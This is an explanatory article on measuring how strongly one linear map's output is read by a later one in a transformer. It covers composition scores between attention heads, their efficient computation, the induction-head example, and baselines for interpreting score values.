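# Measuring how much one linear map's output is read by a later map in a neural network

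## What does it mean for one layer to read what another has written?

A neural network passes vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a series of layers. Much of the computation in each layer is multiplication by a matrix of weights, which are numbers set during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use those weights and the network's internal activity to try to recover the algorithm the network runs. To do this, they have to establish which layers depend on which. In a modern language model, this is not obvious from the layout, because each layer adds its result to a shared vector that any later layer can read.

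Suppose an earlier matrix A writes a vector into the shared space and a later matrix B multiplies whatever is there. The product BA then describes everything that passes directly from A to B. Several measures reduce BA to a single number, but they often rank the same connections differently, mostly because "how much does B read from A?" has more than one meaning.

### Linear maps, strengths and norms

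A linear map is a function from vectors to vectors that respects addition and scaling, and in practice it amounts to multiplication by a matrix. The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix M into a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece measures how far the input lies along an input direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by a strength σᵢ (the singular value), and writes the result along an output direction uᵢ. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The rank of the matrix, r, is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. The inputs at right angles to every vᵢ produce zero and form the null space or kernel, ker M. The vectors that M can produce form its image, im M.

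When an upstream map A and a downstream map B share a space, the two sets that matter are A's write subspace and B's read subspace. The write subspace is im A, the span of A's output directions. The read subspace is the span of B's input directions, and everything perpendicular to it is in ker B.

Two norms summarise how large a matrix is. The Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and the spectral norm ‖M‖₂ is the largest singular value. A matrix with singular values 4 and 3 has a Frobenius norm of 5 and a spectral norm of 4. For random inputs of length one, with every direction equally likely, the mean squared length of the output is ‖M‖_F² divided by the number of input dimensions. Inputs from real text are not spread evenly across directions, so their average can differ. The spectral norm is the length of the longest output that any input of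 length one can produce. For a matrix of rank 64, the Frobenius norm can be up to eight times the spectral norm (the square root of 64).

### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is only the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix, and "writes" to it by adding the result of multiplying by its output matrix. Both words mean only these operations.

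Layers only add to the residual stream, so one layer's write matrix can be multiplied by a later layer's read matrix, even when the layers are far apart. Elhage and colleagues call the product virtual weights, a direct connection between the two layers that isn't stored in any single matrix. A written vector stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative.

The shared space is crowded. An MLP layer, the part of a transformer made of individual neurons, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that by the 25th layer of a 50-layer model, the stream has already passed a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions, with as many again still to come. Attention heads, the other main component, each work in a small slice of the space, so two heads can in principle use separate slices and not interact. Whether a given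 pair does so has to be measured.

The measurement has to use quantities that don't depend on the coordinates, such as singular values, norms and angles. If we rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So it means nothing by itself that two matrices both have large entries for coordinate 412.

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is still a standard test subject for interpretability researchers. Its stream has d = 768 dimensions, and it has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each head works with 64 dimensions and uses four matrices to move information from one token's stream to another's. The query matrix W_Q, the key matrix W_K and the value matrix W_V read from the stream, each turning 768 numbers into 64. The output matrix W_O writes to the stream, turning 64 numbers back into 768.

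W_Q produces a query at the receiving token, and W_K produces a key at that token and at every token before it. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. W_V produces a value at each token. The head averages the values according to the attention weights, and W_O writes the average into the receiving token's stream.

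The four matrices act only in pairs, which is why researchers usually multiply them together:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K  and  W_OV = W_O W_V

Both products are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64. The QK matrix determines where the head moves information from, and the OV matrix determines what it moves.

With two heads in different layers, the earlier head's OV matrix is the natural choice for A. There are three candidates for B, because the earlier head's output can enter the later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes the content it moves. In V-composition, the pair behaves like one additional head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this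 division to selectively cut such paths in a two-layer model and find the ones that the model's task depends on.

In a well-known example of K-composition, one head copies information about each token into the residual stream of the next token. A later head, called an induction head, builds its keys from that information. When a token appears a second time, the induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises the probability that the same token will follow again. Without the earlier head's output in its keys, the induction head could not pick out which token to attend to.

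Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its spread, and applies learned weights. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor differs from token to token, so a calculation from weights alone gets the direct signal right only up to a scale factor that varies by token.

### Why counting dimensions fails

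Nearly every pair of maps in a trained network satisfies the simplest definition of reading, so that definition can't tell most pairs apart. Under this definition, B reads A unless B sends everything A can write to zero, which happens exactly when im A lies inside ker B, or equivalently when BA = 0.

An obvious repair is to ask for a degree. A reasonable score C(A, B) ought to equal 1 exactly when the only vector common to im A and ker B is zero, so that nothing A writes vanishes completely. It ought to equal 0 exactly when im A lies inside ker B. Between these extremes it ought to rise smoothly as the overlap between what A writes and what B reads grows. Counting dimensions gives a candidate:

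C(A, B) = 1 − dim(im A ∩ ker B) / dim(im A)

If A writes to four dimensions and three of them lie in B's null space, the score is 1/4. The expression also equals rank(BA) divided by rank(A), the fraction of A's dimensions that get through B at all. It meets the conditions at both ends, and it never falls when more dimensions get through.

The formula is not smooth, which makes it unusable for trained matrices. When A writes along one direction and B reads along one, the formula gives 0 if the directions are at exactly 90 degrees and 1 if they are at 89.9 degrees, even though less than 0.2 per cent of the length of A's output reaches B at 89.9 degrees. Gradient descent in finite-precision arithmetic can't be expected to produce exact right angles.

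The formula returns a perfect 1 for practically any two attention heads because of their dimensions alone. In GPT-2 small, a later head's QK matrix has a 704-dimensional null space if it has its full rank of 64, and an earlier head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace. The whole space has 768 dimensions, and subspaces in general position meet only at zero if their dimensions add up to no more than this total, as 704 and 64 do. The formula therefore returns 1 even for two heads with random weights, where only 64/768, or one twelfth, of the squared length of a typical output would lie in the read subspace.

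Counting dimensions can also overstate how much a layer reads, as the unembedding of GPT-2 small shows. The unembedding is the last matrix in a language model, and it converts the final stream vector into one score per vocabulary item. In GPT-2 small it maps 768 dimensions to 50,257. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that its singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, so the unembedding barely responds to about a dozen directions. They call these an effective null space. A group of neurons in the last layer, with unusually large output weights, writes almost exclusively to these directions. A dimension count that treats any strength above zero as full strength would record those neurons as completely read. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports similar near-zero tails in GPT-2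 small and GPT-2 medium, slightly shorter after fine-tuning.

### Three quantities in place of one

When we account for strengths and angles, "how much" can mean three different quantities. P_R denotes the projection onto B's read subspace, and P_W denotes the projection onto A's write subspace. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps only the part of the vector that lies in that subspace.

The *surviving share* is the fraction of A's output that lies where B can read it:

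‖P_R A‖_F² / ‖A‖_F²

It takes account of how strongly A writes along each direction, and ignores how strongly B reads.

The *sensitivity share* is the fraction of B's responsiveness that points at A's write subspace:

‖B P_W‖_F² / ‖B‖_F²

Here B's strengths count and A's do not. A low value means that B responds mainly to directions in which A never writes.

The *signal size* is the norm of the composite BA, using ‖BA‖_F for the average over input directions or ‖BA‖₂ for the worst case. Each pair of an output direction of A and an input direction of B contributes the product of A's strength, B's strength and the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A strong write along a direction that B reads weakly can therefore produce the same signal size as a weak write along a direction that B reads strongly.

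Small examples show how much the three can differ. In them, e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the shared space, and the numbers are singular values.

| A writes | B reads | Surviving share | Sensitivity share | Signal size ‖BA‖_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 along e₁ | 0.1 along e₁, 10 along e₂ | 100% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 1 along e₁, 10 along e₂ | 10 along e₁ | 1% | 100% | 10 |
| 10 along e₁, 0.1 along e₂ | 0.1 along e₁, 10 along e₂ | 100% | 100% | 1.4 |
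| 10 along e₁, 0.1 along e₂ | 10 along e₁, 0.1 along e₂ | 100% | 100% | 100 |

In the top row, all of A's output lies in B's read subspace, but A's direction accounts for almost none of what B responds to. In the next row, B does not respond to most of A's output, but it also responds to nothing outside A's write subspace. The last two rows have identical subspaces and shares, but their signals differ by a factor of about seventy because in one of them B responds weakly to the directions in which A writes strongly.

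Which of the three measures to use depends on the question. The surviving share is needed to tell whether a head's output goes unused, while the sensitivity share is more useful for tracing the sources of a later head's behaviour. Signal size is closest to what happens in the forward pass, but it doubles whenever A doubles, so it is hard to interpret without a reference value. The composition score provides one by dividing ‖BA‖_F by the product of the Frobenius norms of A and B. One can also ignore how strongly A writes and B reads each direction, and measure only the principal angles between the subspace A writes to and the subspace B reads from.

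The shares have a weakness of their own, which is that they need a boundary between what a map reads and what it does not. For a single head the boundary is given, since 64 dimensions are in and 704 are out. An MLP layer's input matrix in GPT-2 small has 3,072 rows and in general no null space at all, so the surviving share is 100 per cent whatever A may be. Stolfo and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a cutoff. They took the 12 weakest input directions of GPT-2 small's unembedding as its effective null space and computed, for each neuron, the length of its output vector inside that space divided by the vector's full length:

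ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w‖ / ‖w‖

where w is the neuron's output vector and the columns of V₀ are the 12 directions. The surviving share is then 1 − ρ². The cutoff is a judgement; for LLaMA2 7B, a larger model from Meta, they used 40 directions, about one per cent of the stream.

These neurons also show that a low value doesn't rule out an effect on the output. The direct product BA is close to zero for such a neuron, but the neuron still adds length to the stream, which raises the divisor in the final layer normalisation and shrinks all the scores together. This makes the model less confident, while its top prediction mostly stays the same.

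### Wiring diagrams without inputs

Computing such numbers from weights is appealing because it doesn't require choosing any text. The more common way to find connections is to run a model on selected sentences and observe or alter its internal activity, so the findings depend on the sentences. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, motivate their work with this contrast, arguing that weights can reveal properties of a model that hold across inputs. They score every pair of an earlier and a later head and draw the highest-scoring pairs as arrows in a "wiring diagram".

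GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. The later head can read the earlier one's output through its queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 possible arrows in the diagram. That is far too many to test by hand on well-chosen sentences, but they are quick to compute from the matrices. An arrow means that if the earlier head writes strongly on some text, the later head's queries, keys or values will shift. The text determines how often the earlier head does write, and along which of its 64 directions.

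## How is the composition score computed?

The composition score attaches a number to each of these arrows. Elhage and colleagues define it as follows:

C(B, A) = ‖BA‖_F / (‖B‖_F ‖A‖_F)

The Frobenius norm of a product never exceeds the product of the Frobenius norms, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Doubling every entry of A doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the score doesn't change. For two attention heads, A is always the earlier head's OV matrix, and B depends on the kind of composition.

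| Version | Earlier head's output enters the later head's | B, from the later head |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | queries | W_QKᵀ |
| K-composition | keys | W_QK |
| V-composition | values | W_OV |

### Why the query version has a transpose

Without the transpose, the Q score would simply repeat the K score. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows where it comes from by multiplying out the attention score, as Yamagiwa and colleagues also do. If the receiving token has stream vector x and a token it can attend to has stream vector y, the later head's attention score for the two is xᵀ W_QK y, up to a fixed divisor. The earlier head writes at every token, so part of x and part of y come from it. Call those parts s and t, and the remainders x₀ and y₀. Then

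xᵀ W_QK y = x₀ᵀ W_QK y₀ + x₀ᵀ W_QK t + sᵀ W_QK y₀ + sᵀ W_QK t

In x₀ᵀ W_QK t, the earlier head's output t enters through the key, and W_QK multiplies it. In sᵀ W_QK y₀, the output s enters through the query, to the left of the matrix. This number equals y₀ᵀ W_QKᵀ s, so W_QKᵀ multiplies s.

The term sᵀ W_QK t contains the earlier head on both sides and has no score of its own. Wang proves that if we normalised it like the Q and K scores, it could not exceed either score for the same pair of heads. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, it was at most 0.35 times the smaller of the two. These results describe only the weights. The term grows with the square of the size of the earlier head's output, so it can still matter on text where that output is large.

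Some papers and software libraries store the transposes of W_Q, W_K and W_V. An accidentally transposed QK matrix is still 768 by 768, so it raises no error, but the Q and K scores are swapped. Wang's code guards against this by comparing its QK and OV matrices with those of an independent library when it loads a model.

### The score as an average over pairs of directions

To see what makes a score high, we can write out the SVDs of both maps. As before, uⱼ are A's output directions and vᵢ are B's input directions. Let aⱼ be A's input directions and bᵢ be B's output directions. Multiplying the two sums gives

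BA = Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢ(B) σⱼ(A) (vᵢ·uⱼ) bᵢaⱼᵀ

Each matrix bᵢaⱼᵀ has a Frobenius norm of one. Any two of them are also at right angles, in the sense that multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero. Pythagoras's theorem therefore applies, and the squares of the coefficients add:

‖BA‖_F² = Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢ(B)² σⱼ(A)² (vᵢ·uⱼ)²

Neither aⱼ nor bᵢ appears in the result. Only the strengths matter, together with the angles between the directions in the shared space. Now divide by the squared norms of A and B. Let pᵢ be the fraction of ‖B‖_F² that comes from B's i-th singular value, qⱼ the fraction of ‖A‖_F² that comes from A's j-th, and θᵢⱼ the angle between vᵢ and uⱼ:

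C² = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ cos²θᵢⱼ

The weights pᵢqⱼ add up to one, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. A pair of directions contributes a lot only if A writes strongly along one, B reads strongly along the other, and the two nearly coincide.

The score is 0 exactly when BA = 0. It reaches 1 only if both maps have rank one and A's single output direction is B's single input direction, up to sign. Maps with more directions score below 1 because one direction of B can't coincide with several perpendicular directions of A. For example, if two heads use exactly the same 64-dimensional subspace, each with 64 equal singular values, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs of directions coincide and the rest are perpendicular, so C² is 1/64 and the score is 0.125.

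Wang considers the extreme case in which A and B are both the identity matrix, so everything passes through unchanged. The score is then 1/√d, or about 0.036 with 768 dimensions. Wang defends this result by arguing that a pair coupled equally along every direction shows no selective alignment. That is reasonable if we want to find heads with a channel of their own, but it also means that a low score is poor evidence that little gets through.

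A high score is more informative than a low one. The squared score can't exceed the surviving share, because removing the part of A's output that B can't read leaves BA unchanged, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. By the same argument with the roles of A and B exchanged, the squared score can't exceed the sensitivity share either. A score of 0.5 therefore guarantees that at least a quarter of A's squared output lies in B's read subspace and at least a quarter of B's squared strength lies in A's write subspace.

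### An example with two directions

Suppose A has singular values 3 and 1, B has singular values 2 and 0.5, and A writes to the same plane that B reads from. Their Frobenius norms are √10 and √4.25, and the product of the norms is 6.52.

If B's strong input direction lines up with A's strong output direction, the composite has singular values 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Its norm is 6.02 and the score is 0.92. If B's strong input direction lines up with A's weak output direction, the singular values are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × 2 = 2. The norm drops to 2.5 and the score to 0.38. The surviving share and the sensitivity share are 100 per cent in both cases because the subspaces coincide.

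For positions in between, let θ be the angle between A's strong output direction and B's strong input direction. The expansion gives

C(θ) = √((36.25 cos²θ + 6.25 sin²θ) / 42.5)

where 36.25 is 6² + 0.5², 6.25 is 1.5² + 2², and 42.5 is 10 × 4.25.

| θ | Score |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.82 |
| 45° | 0.71 |
| 60° | 0.57 |
| 90° | 0.38 |

The angle affects the score here only because each map is stronger along one direction than the other. If A's output were equally strong along its two directions, the score would be 0.71 at every angle.

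Yamagiwa and colleagues count this dependence on strength as a limitation. They want to know how far two heads' subspaces overlap as a whole, and the score can mostly reflect how a few dominant directions line up. In the example, the subspaces stay identical while the score falls from 0.92 to 0.38. With random inputs, however, the root-mean-square length of what B produces from A's output is 2.4 times as large at 0° as at 90°, and someone who wants to predict the size of the effect would want the score to reflect that difference.

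### From 768 by 768 matrices to 64 by 64

Multiplying two 768 by 768 matrices takes about 450 million multiplications, and GPT-2 small has 28,512 scores to compute. There is a much cheaper way, which gives exactly the same number. For K-composition, with W_Q and W_K from the later head and W_O and W_V from the earlier one,

BA = W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V = W_Qᵀ M W_V,  where M = W_K W_O

M is only 64 by 64. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the later head's key changes when the earlier head writes one unit of its j-th output column.

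The rest of the calculation uses the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared Frobenius norm of any matrix X equals the trace of XᵀX, and the trace of a product stays the same when its first factor moves to the end. Wang uses both facts:

‖BA‖_F² = tr(W_Vᵀ Mᵀ W_Q W_Qᵀ M W_V) = tr(Mᵀ G_Q M G_V)

Here G_Q = W_Q W_Qᵀ and G_V = W_V W_Vᵀ, and both are 64 by 64. The denominator shrinks in the same way. With G_K = W_K W_Kᵀ and G_O = W_Oᵀ W_O, the squared norm of the later head's QK matrix is tr(G_Q G_K), and that of the earlier head's OV matrix is tr(G_O G_V). The complete K score is

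C = √( tr(Mᵀ G_Q M G_V) / (tr(G_Q G_K) · tr(G_O G_V)) )

The other two versions differ only in M and in the matrix that replaces G_Q in the numerator, except that V-composition also uses a different norm for the later head.

| Version | M (later head × earlier head) | Weights from the later head | Weights from the earlier head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | W_Q W_O | G_K | G_V |
| K-composition | W_K W_O | G_Q | G_V |
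| V-composition | W_V W_O | G_O | G_V |

A program computes the G matrices once per head and reuses them for every pair. The largest remaining step for each pair is computing M, which takes about three million multiplications, 144 times fewer than the full product. On one consumer graphics card, Wang computed all three scores for every pair in GPT-2 small in 0.1 seconds. The same computation took 14 seconds for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters.

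In K-composition, the earlier head writes with W_O and the later head's keys read with W_K. W_Q and W_V are not involved in that link, but in the formula G_Q and G_V weight every part of it.

In a small example, each head has two internal dimensions instead of 64. The earlier head's W_O writes along two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂. The later head's W_K reads e₁ and a third direction that the earlier head never uses, and its W_Q gives both key entries the same weight. If W_V feeds e₁ with strength 10 and e₂ with strength 1, the K score is 0.70. Swapping the two strengths lowers the score to 0.07, even though W_O, W_K and M don't change.

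Wang argues that this weighting is right, at least on the query side. If no query responds to some part of the key, that part can't change where the head attends, but a score that used W_K alone would still count it in full. A similar argument applies to W_V, because an output column that receives little from W_V contributes little to the head's output. This argument is weaker in practice, because the strengths in W_V describe what the head sends when its inputs are spread evenly over all directions. If the input direction behind the strength of 10 rarely occurs in real text, 0.70 is too high.

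### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Elhage and colleagues first applied the score to a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They computed all three versions for every pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head, and subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Most pairs composed much less than random matrices would. K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads stood out.

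The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends mostly to the token immediately before the current one. In this model, it also gives smaller amounts of attention to the current token and the token two places back. The second-layer heads are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If the current token has not appeared before, they attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect.

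Both definitions concern attention weights on actual text, so one can identify the heads without a composition score. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) does this by running the model on sequences in which one segment occurs twice. Its previous-token score is the average attention weight from each token to the one before it. Its induction score is the average attention weight from each token in the segment's second occurrence to the token the model should copy next. If the two occurrences start L positions apart, that token is L − 1 positions back.

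Suppose a text contains the words "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, and treat each word as one token. At "Curie", the previous-token head has added information about "Marie" to the stream. At the second "Marie", the induction head's query comes from "Marie", and its key at "Curie" includes the added information about "Marie". The query and key match, so the head attends to "Curie", and its OV matrix raises the probability that "Curie" comes next.

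In terms of matrices, a previous-token head that puts all its attention on the preceding token writes A xⱼ₋₁ into the stream of token j, where xⱼ₋₁ is the stream vector of the token before it. Through the key, this adds the following to the induction head's attention score between the present token i and token j:

xᵢᵀ W_QK W_OV xⱼ₋₁ = xᵢᵀ (BA) xⱼ₋₁

The composite BA compares the current token with the token before j. The mechanism works only if the result is large and positive when the two tokens are the same.

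The composition score measures only how large the K-composition term is. Replacing BA with −BA leaves the score unchanged, but the head would then attend less to matching tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore also examined eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line. In a matrix that compares tokens with tokens, positive eigenvalues indicate that tokens tend to match themselves. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues of the K-composition term were overwhelmingly positive. The eigenvalues of the OV circuit were too, which shows that the heads copy what they attend to. A high K-composition score does not make these results likely, so the check could have failed. The heads also behaved as expected on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others does not help.

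### The error in the published diagram

The diagram of composition scores that Elhage and colleagues first published was wrong. Chris Olah, a co-author, later traced the mistake to a library the team had written to speed up calculations with long products of narrow matrices. The library moved factors from one end of a product to the other, which preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues. It did the same when computing the Frobenius norm, which depends on the singular values, and moving factors can change those.

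Swapping the factors of a matrix product can change its norm, as two small matrices show. Let Y keep the first coordinate of a vector and set the second to zero. Let X move the second coordinate into first place and discard the original first coordinate. Applying Y and then X always gives zero, because Y has already removed the coordinate that X would move. Applying X and then Y leaves the second coordinate in first place. The product XY therefore has norm 0 and YX has norm 1, though both have trace 0 and only zero eigenvalues. Wang's shortcut is valid because it moves a factor from one end of the product to the other inside the trace of (BA)ᵀBA, which doesn't change the trace.

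For K-composition, the library should have returned ‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V‖_F. It returned one of these instead:

‖W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ‖_F  or  ‖W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O‖_F

Both contain M = W_K W_O, as they should, but they also contain W_V W_Qᵀ, which measures whether the later head's queries read from the same directions as the earlier head's values. A pair of heads scores high only if both links are present. An induction head and its previous-token head have both, since each has to read which token is at its own position, but there is no reason to expect both in most other pairs. So the faulty score picked out the induction circuit very well and filtered out other kinds of composition.

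That also made the mistake hard to spot. The wrong products are valid 64 by 64 matrices, so the code ran without errors, and the picture agreed with the attention patterns. Multiplying out the full matrices for one pair of heads and comparing the norms would have revealed the mistake.

In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The original reading, in which a single first-layer head supplied all the significant composition, was therefore too simple. The extra link is consistent with the team's earlier observation that some induction heads in other two-layer models seem to match more than one preceding token. Even the link between previous-token heads and induction heads doesn't always show up clearly. Yamagiwa and colleagues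 computed the score on a different two-layer model and found it high for only one of the two pairs where they expected it to be.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the diagram also suggests that V-composition matters little in the 2021 model. Elhage and colleagues ran the model once and saved its attention patterns. They then ran it again with those patterns fixed, recording each head's output but adding nothing to the stream, so that only the direct path from embedding to unembedding remained. In the next run they added the recorded outputs, which brought in paths through one head. Repeating this step brought in paths through two heads. The drop in the model's prediction error from one run to the next shows how much each length of path contributes. Paths through two heads, which are the ones V-composition creates, contributed little. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, this procedure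 can't measure Q- or K-composition.

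## What counts as a high score?

Two unrelated heads almost never score exactly zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score for random matrices. Most pairs of heads also can't reach 1, however well their directions line up, because their singular values set a lower maximum. A score of 0.1 may be close to a pair's maximum or only a tenth of it.

### The floor

To model two maps that have nothing to do with each other, we can keep all their singular values and turn A's output directions by a random rotation of the shared space, with every rotation equally likely. Each output direction uⱼ is then equally likely to point anywhere. Its squared components along d perpendicular directions add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The weights pᵢqⱼ also add up to 1, so the average squared score is

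E[C²] = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ · (1/d) = 1/d

This average does not depend on the singular values. With d = 768, its square root is 0.036, which we can take as the floor for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small. The floor is lower in wider models. In Pythia-6.9B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.016, so the same score means different things in the two models.

The singular values do affect how far random scores scatter around the floor:

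Var(C²) = 2 (Σᵢ pᵢ² − 1/d)(Σⱼ qⱼ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2))

For equal singular values, this agrees with the variance that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive for the overlap of random subspaces. The sum Σpᵢ² is 1/64 when a head's strength is spread evenly over 64 directions, and 1 when it all lies in one direction. If both heads are spread evenly in this way, the standard deviation of C² is 2 per cent of its mean, and nearly every random rotation gives a score between 0.035 and 0.037. If each map has only one direction, the standard deviation is 1.4 times the mean, and about one rotation in twenty gives a score of 0.07 or more.

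Trained heads lie between these extremes. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that in the highest-scoring pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, 10 to 100 of the 4,096 pairs of directions typically account for most of the squared score. They attribute the exceptions to heads in the middle layers, whose singular values are more even than those of early QK matrices or late OV matrices. A single threshold would therefore be strict for some pairs of heads and lax for others. For example, a random rotation would almost never produce a score as high as 0.05 between two heads with even singular values, but one in six would do so between two rank-one maps.

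### The ceiling

When the singular values are fixed, rotation changes the score only through the squared cosines cos²θᵢⱼ. These form a table with one row for each of B's input directions and one column for each of A's output directions. No row or column can add up to more than 1, because a unit vector's squared components along perpendicular directions can't total more than 1. The score is highest when each direction of B coincides with one direction of A, with the strongest paired with the strongest, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on.

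The order matters because of a simple inequality. If A has squared strengths a₁ > a₂ and B has b₁ > b₂, pairing them in order gives a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. This exceeds the crossed pairing by (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂), which is positive. Von Neumann's trace inequality extends the result to any number of directions and to rotations in which the directions coincide only partly:

‖BA‖_F² ≤ Σᵢ σᵢ(B)² σᵢ(A)²

Both lists of singular values run from largest to smallest. Dividing by the squared norms gives the highest attainable score:

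C_max = √(Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ)

The score can reach 1 only when both maps have rank one, and the highest possible score drops quickly as the maps' strength spreads over more directions. In the table, both maps have the same distribution of squared strength and d is 768.

| Squared strength of each map | Floor | Ceiling | Standard deviation of random C², relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 0.036 | 1 | 141% |
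| Half in one direction, the rest spread evenly over 63 | 0.036 | 0.50 | 36% |
| Spread evenly over 64 directions | 0.036 | 0.125 | 2% |
| Spread evenly over all 768 directions | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0% |

The ceiling of 0.125 for two heads with 64 equal singular values is only three and a half times the floor. For a map that responds equally to all 768 directions, such as the identity matrix, the floor and the ceiling are equal. Rotating the other map doesn't change the score, so in this case the score doesn't measure alignment.

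### Dividing by the attainable maximum

Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed putting the attainable maximum in the denominator:

C_TS(B, A) = ‖BA‖_F / √(Σᵢ σᵢ(B)² σᵢ(A)²)

This is the composition score divided by its ceiling. It equals 1 whenever the directions of the two maps coincide in order of strength, whatever the maps' ranks. Attention heads require little extra computation because the squared singular values of an OV matrix are the eigenvalues of the 64 by 64 product G_O G_V, those of a QK matrix are the eigenvalues of G_Q G_K, and a program needs to compute them only once per head.

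A forum write-up of the idea mistakenly gives the squared norm of the aligned product as a double sum over i and j, which would make an implementation wrong. The correct expression is the single sum above, because when the directions coincide in order, every pair with i ≠ j is perpendicular and contributes nothing. The double sum equals ‖B‖_F² ‖A‖_F², the square of the original measure's denominator. If aligned maps reached that value, they would all score 1 on the original measure, and it would not need changing.

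In the earlier two-direction example, A had singular values 3 and 1 and B had 2 and 0.5, so the single sum is 36 + 0.25 = 36.25 and the double sum is 42.5. Dividing by the ceiling raises the score from 0.92 to 1 when A's strong direction is matched to B's strong direction, and from 0.38 to 0.42 when it is matched to B's weak one.

Those two maps share a plane, so d is 2 for rotations within it and the chance floor is 0.71. The mismatched score of 0.38 is therefore far below chance, and is the lowest that these singular values allow in a plane. If the same plane lay inside GPT-2 small's residual stream and A's directions could turn anywhere in its 768 dimensions, 0.38 would be more than ten times the floor. Rotating within the plane takes the shared plane as given and tests only whether the maps' strong directions match. Rotating in the whole space also tests whether the maps share a plane.

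A score divided by its ceiling still needs a floor, and the division raises that floor by an amount that varies from pair to pair. Two unrelated heads, each with 64 equal singular values, get a Turner–Strand score of about 0.29, and two unrelated rank-one maps get about 0.036. The identity matrix scores 1 with any partner. A high Turner–Strand score therefore means that a pair comes close to the ceiling set by its singular values, which unrelated maps may also do.

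One way to include both limits is to rescale the squared score:

(C² − 1/d) / (C_max² − 1/d)

The rescaled score is 0 at the floor, 1 at the ceiling and negative below the floor. It is undefined when the floor and ceiling are equal, which is reasonable because orientation makes no difference in that case. A composition score of 0.08 becomes 0.36 for two heads with 64 equal singular values, and 0.005 for two rank-one maps. About 3 per cent of random rotations would give the rank-one maps a composition score of at least 0.08. If all 28,512 arrows in GPT-2 small joined unrelated rank-one maps, several hundred would score above 0.08.

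### When scores fall below the floor

Elhage and colleagues remarked that most heads composed much less than random matrices. This would be an interesting result if it held, since it suggests that heads interfere with one another less than they would by chance. But the evidence is weak, because the remark accompanied the faulty diagram and the later correction doesn't revisit the comparison.

Training could push a score below the floor by turning the earlier head's strong output directions away from the later head's strong input directions. This could help when the earlier head's output would only interfere with the later head. A 768-dimensional space has enough room for this, because it can hold twelve mutually perpendicular 64-dimensional subspaces. If each head's singular values are roughly equal, even a small shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, because a squared score 10 per cent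 below the floor is about five standard deviations away.

Heads with one dominant direction often score below the baseline. When two unrelated rank-one maps are randomly rotated relative to each other, their score falls below the baseline of 0.036 about two thirds of the time. The median is only 0.024, because a few high scores pull the average up. If every head in a model had one dominant direction, most pairs could therefore score below the baseline without any avoidance.

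Two heads may also score low because of how the model divides up the stream, even if neither has adapted to the other. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide streams, the token embeddings and the unembedding were each concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, and that these two sets of dimensions only partly overlapped. If a later head reads mainly from dimensions that the embeddings use, and an earlier head writes mainly to dimensions that only the unembedding uses, their score will be low, and so will the scores of most similar pairs.

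A strong write that later heads don't read has a similar effect, because it increases ‖A‖_F, and so the denominator, but adds little to ‖BA‖_F. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that V-composition scores tend to fall as the denominator rises, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Unread writes would produce this pattern, though the correlation doesn't show that they cause it.

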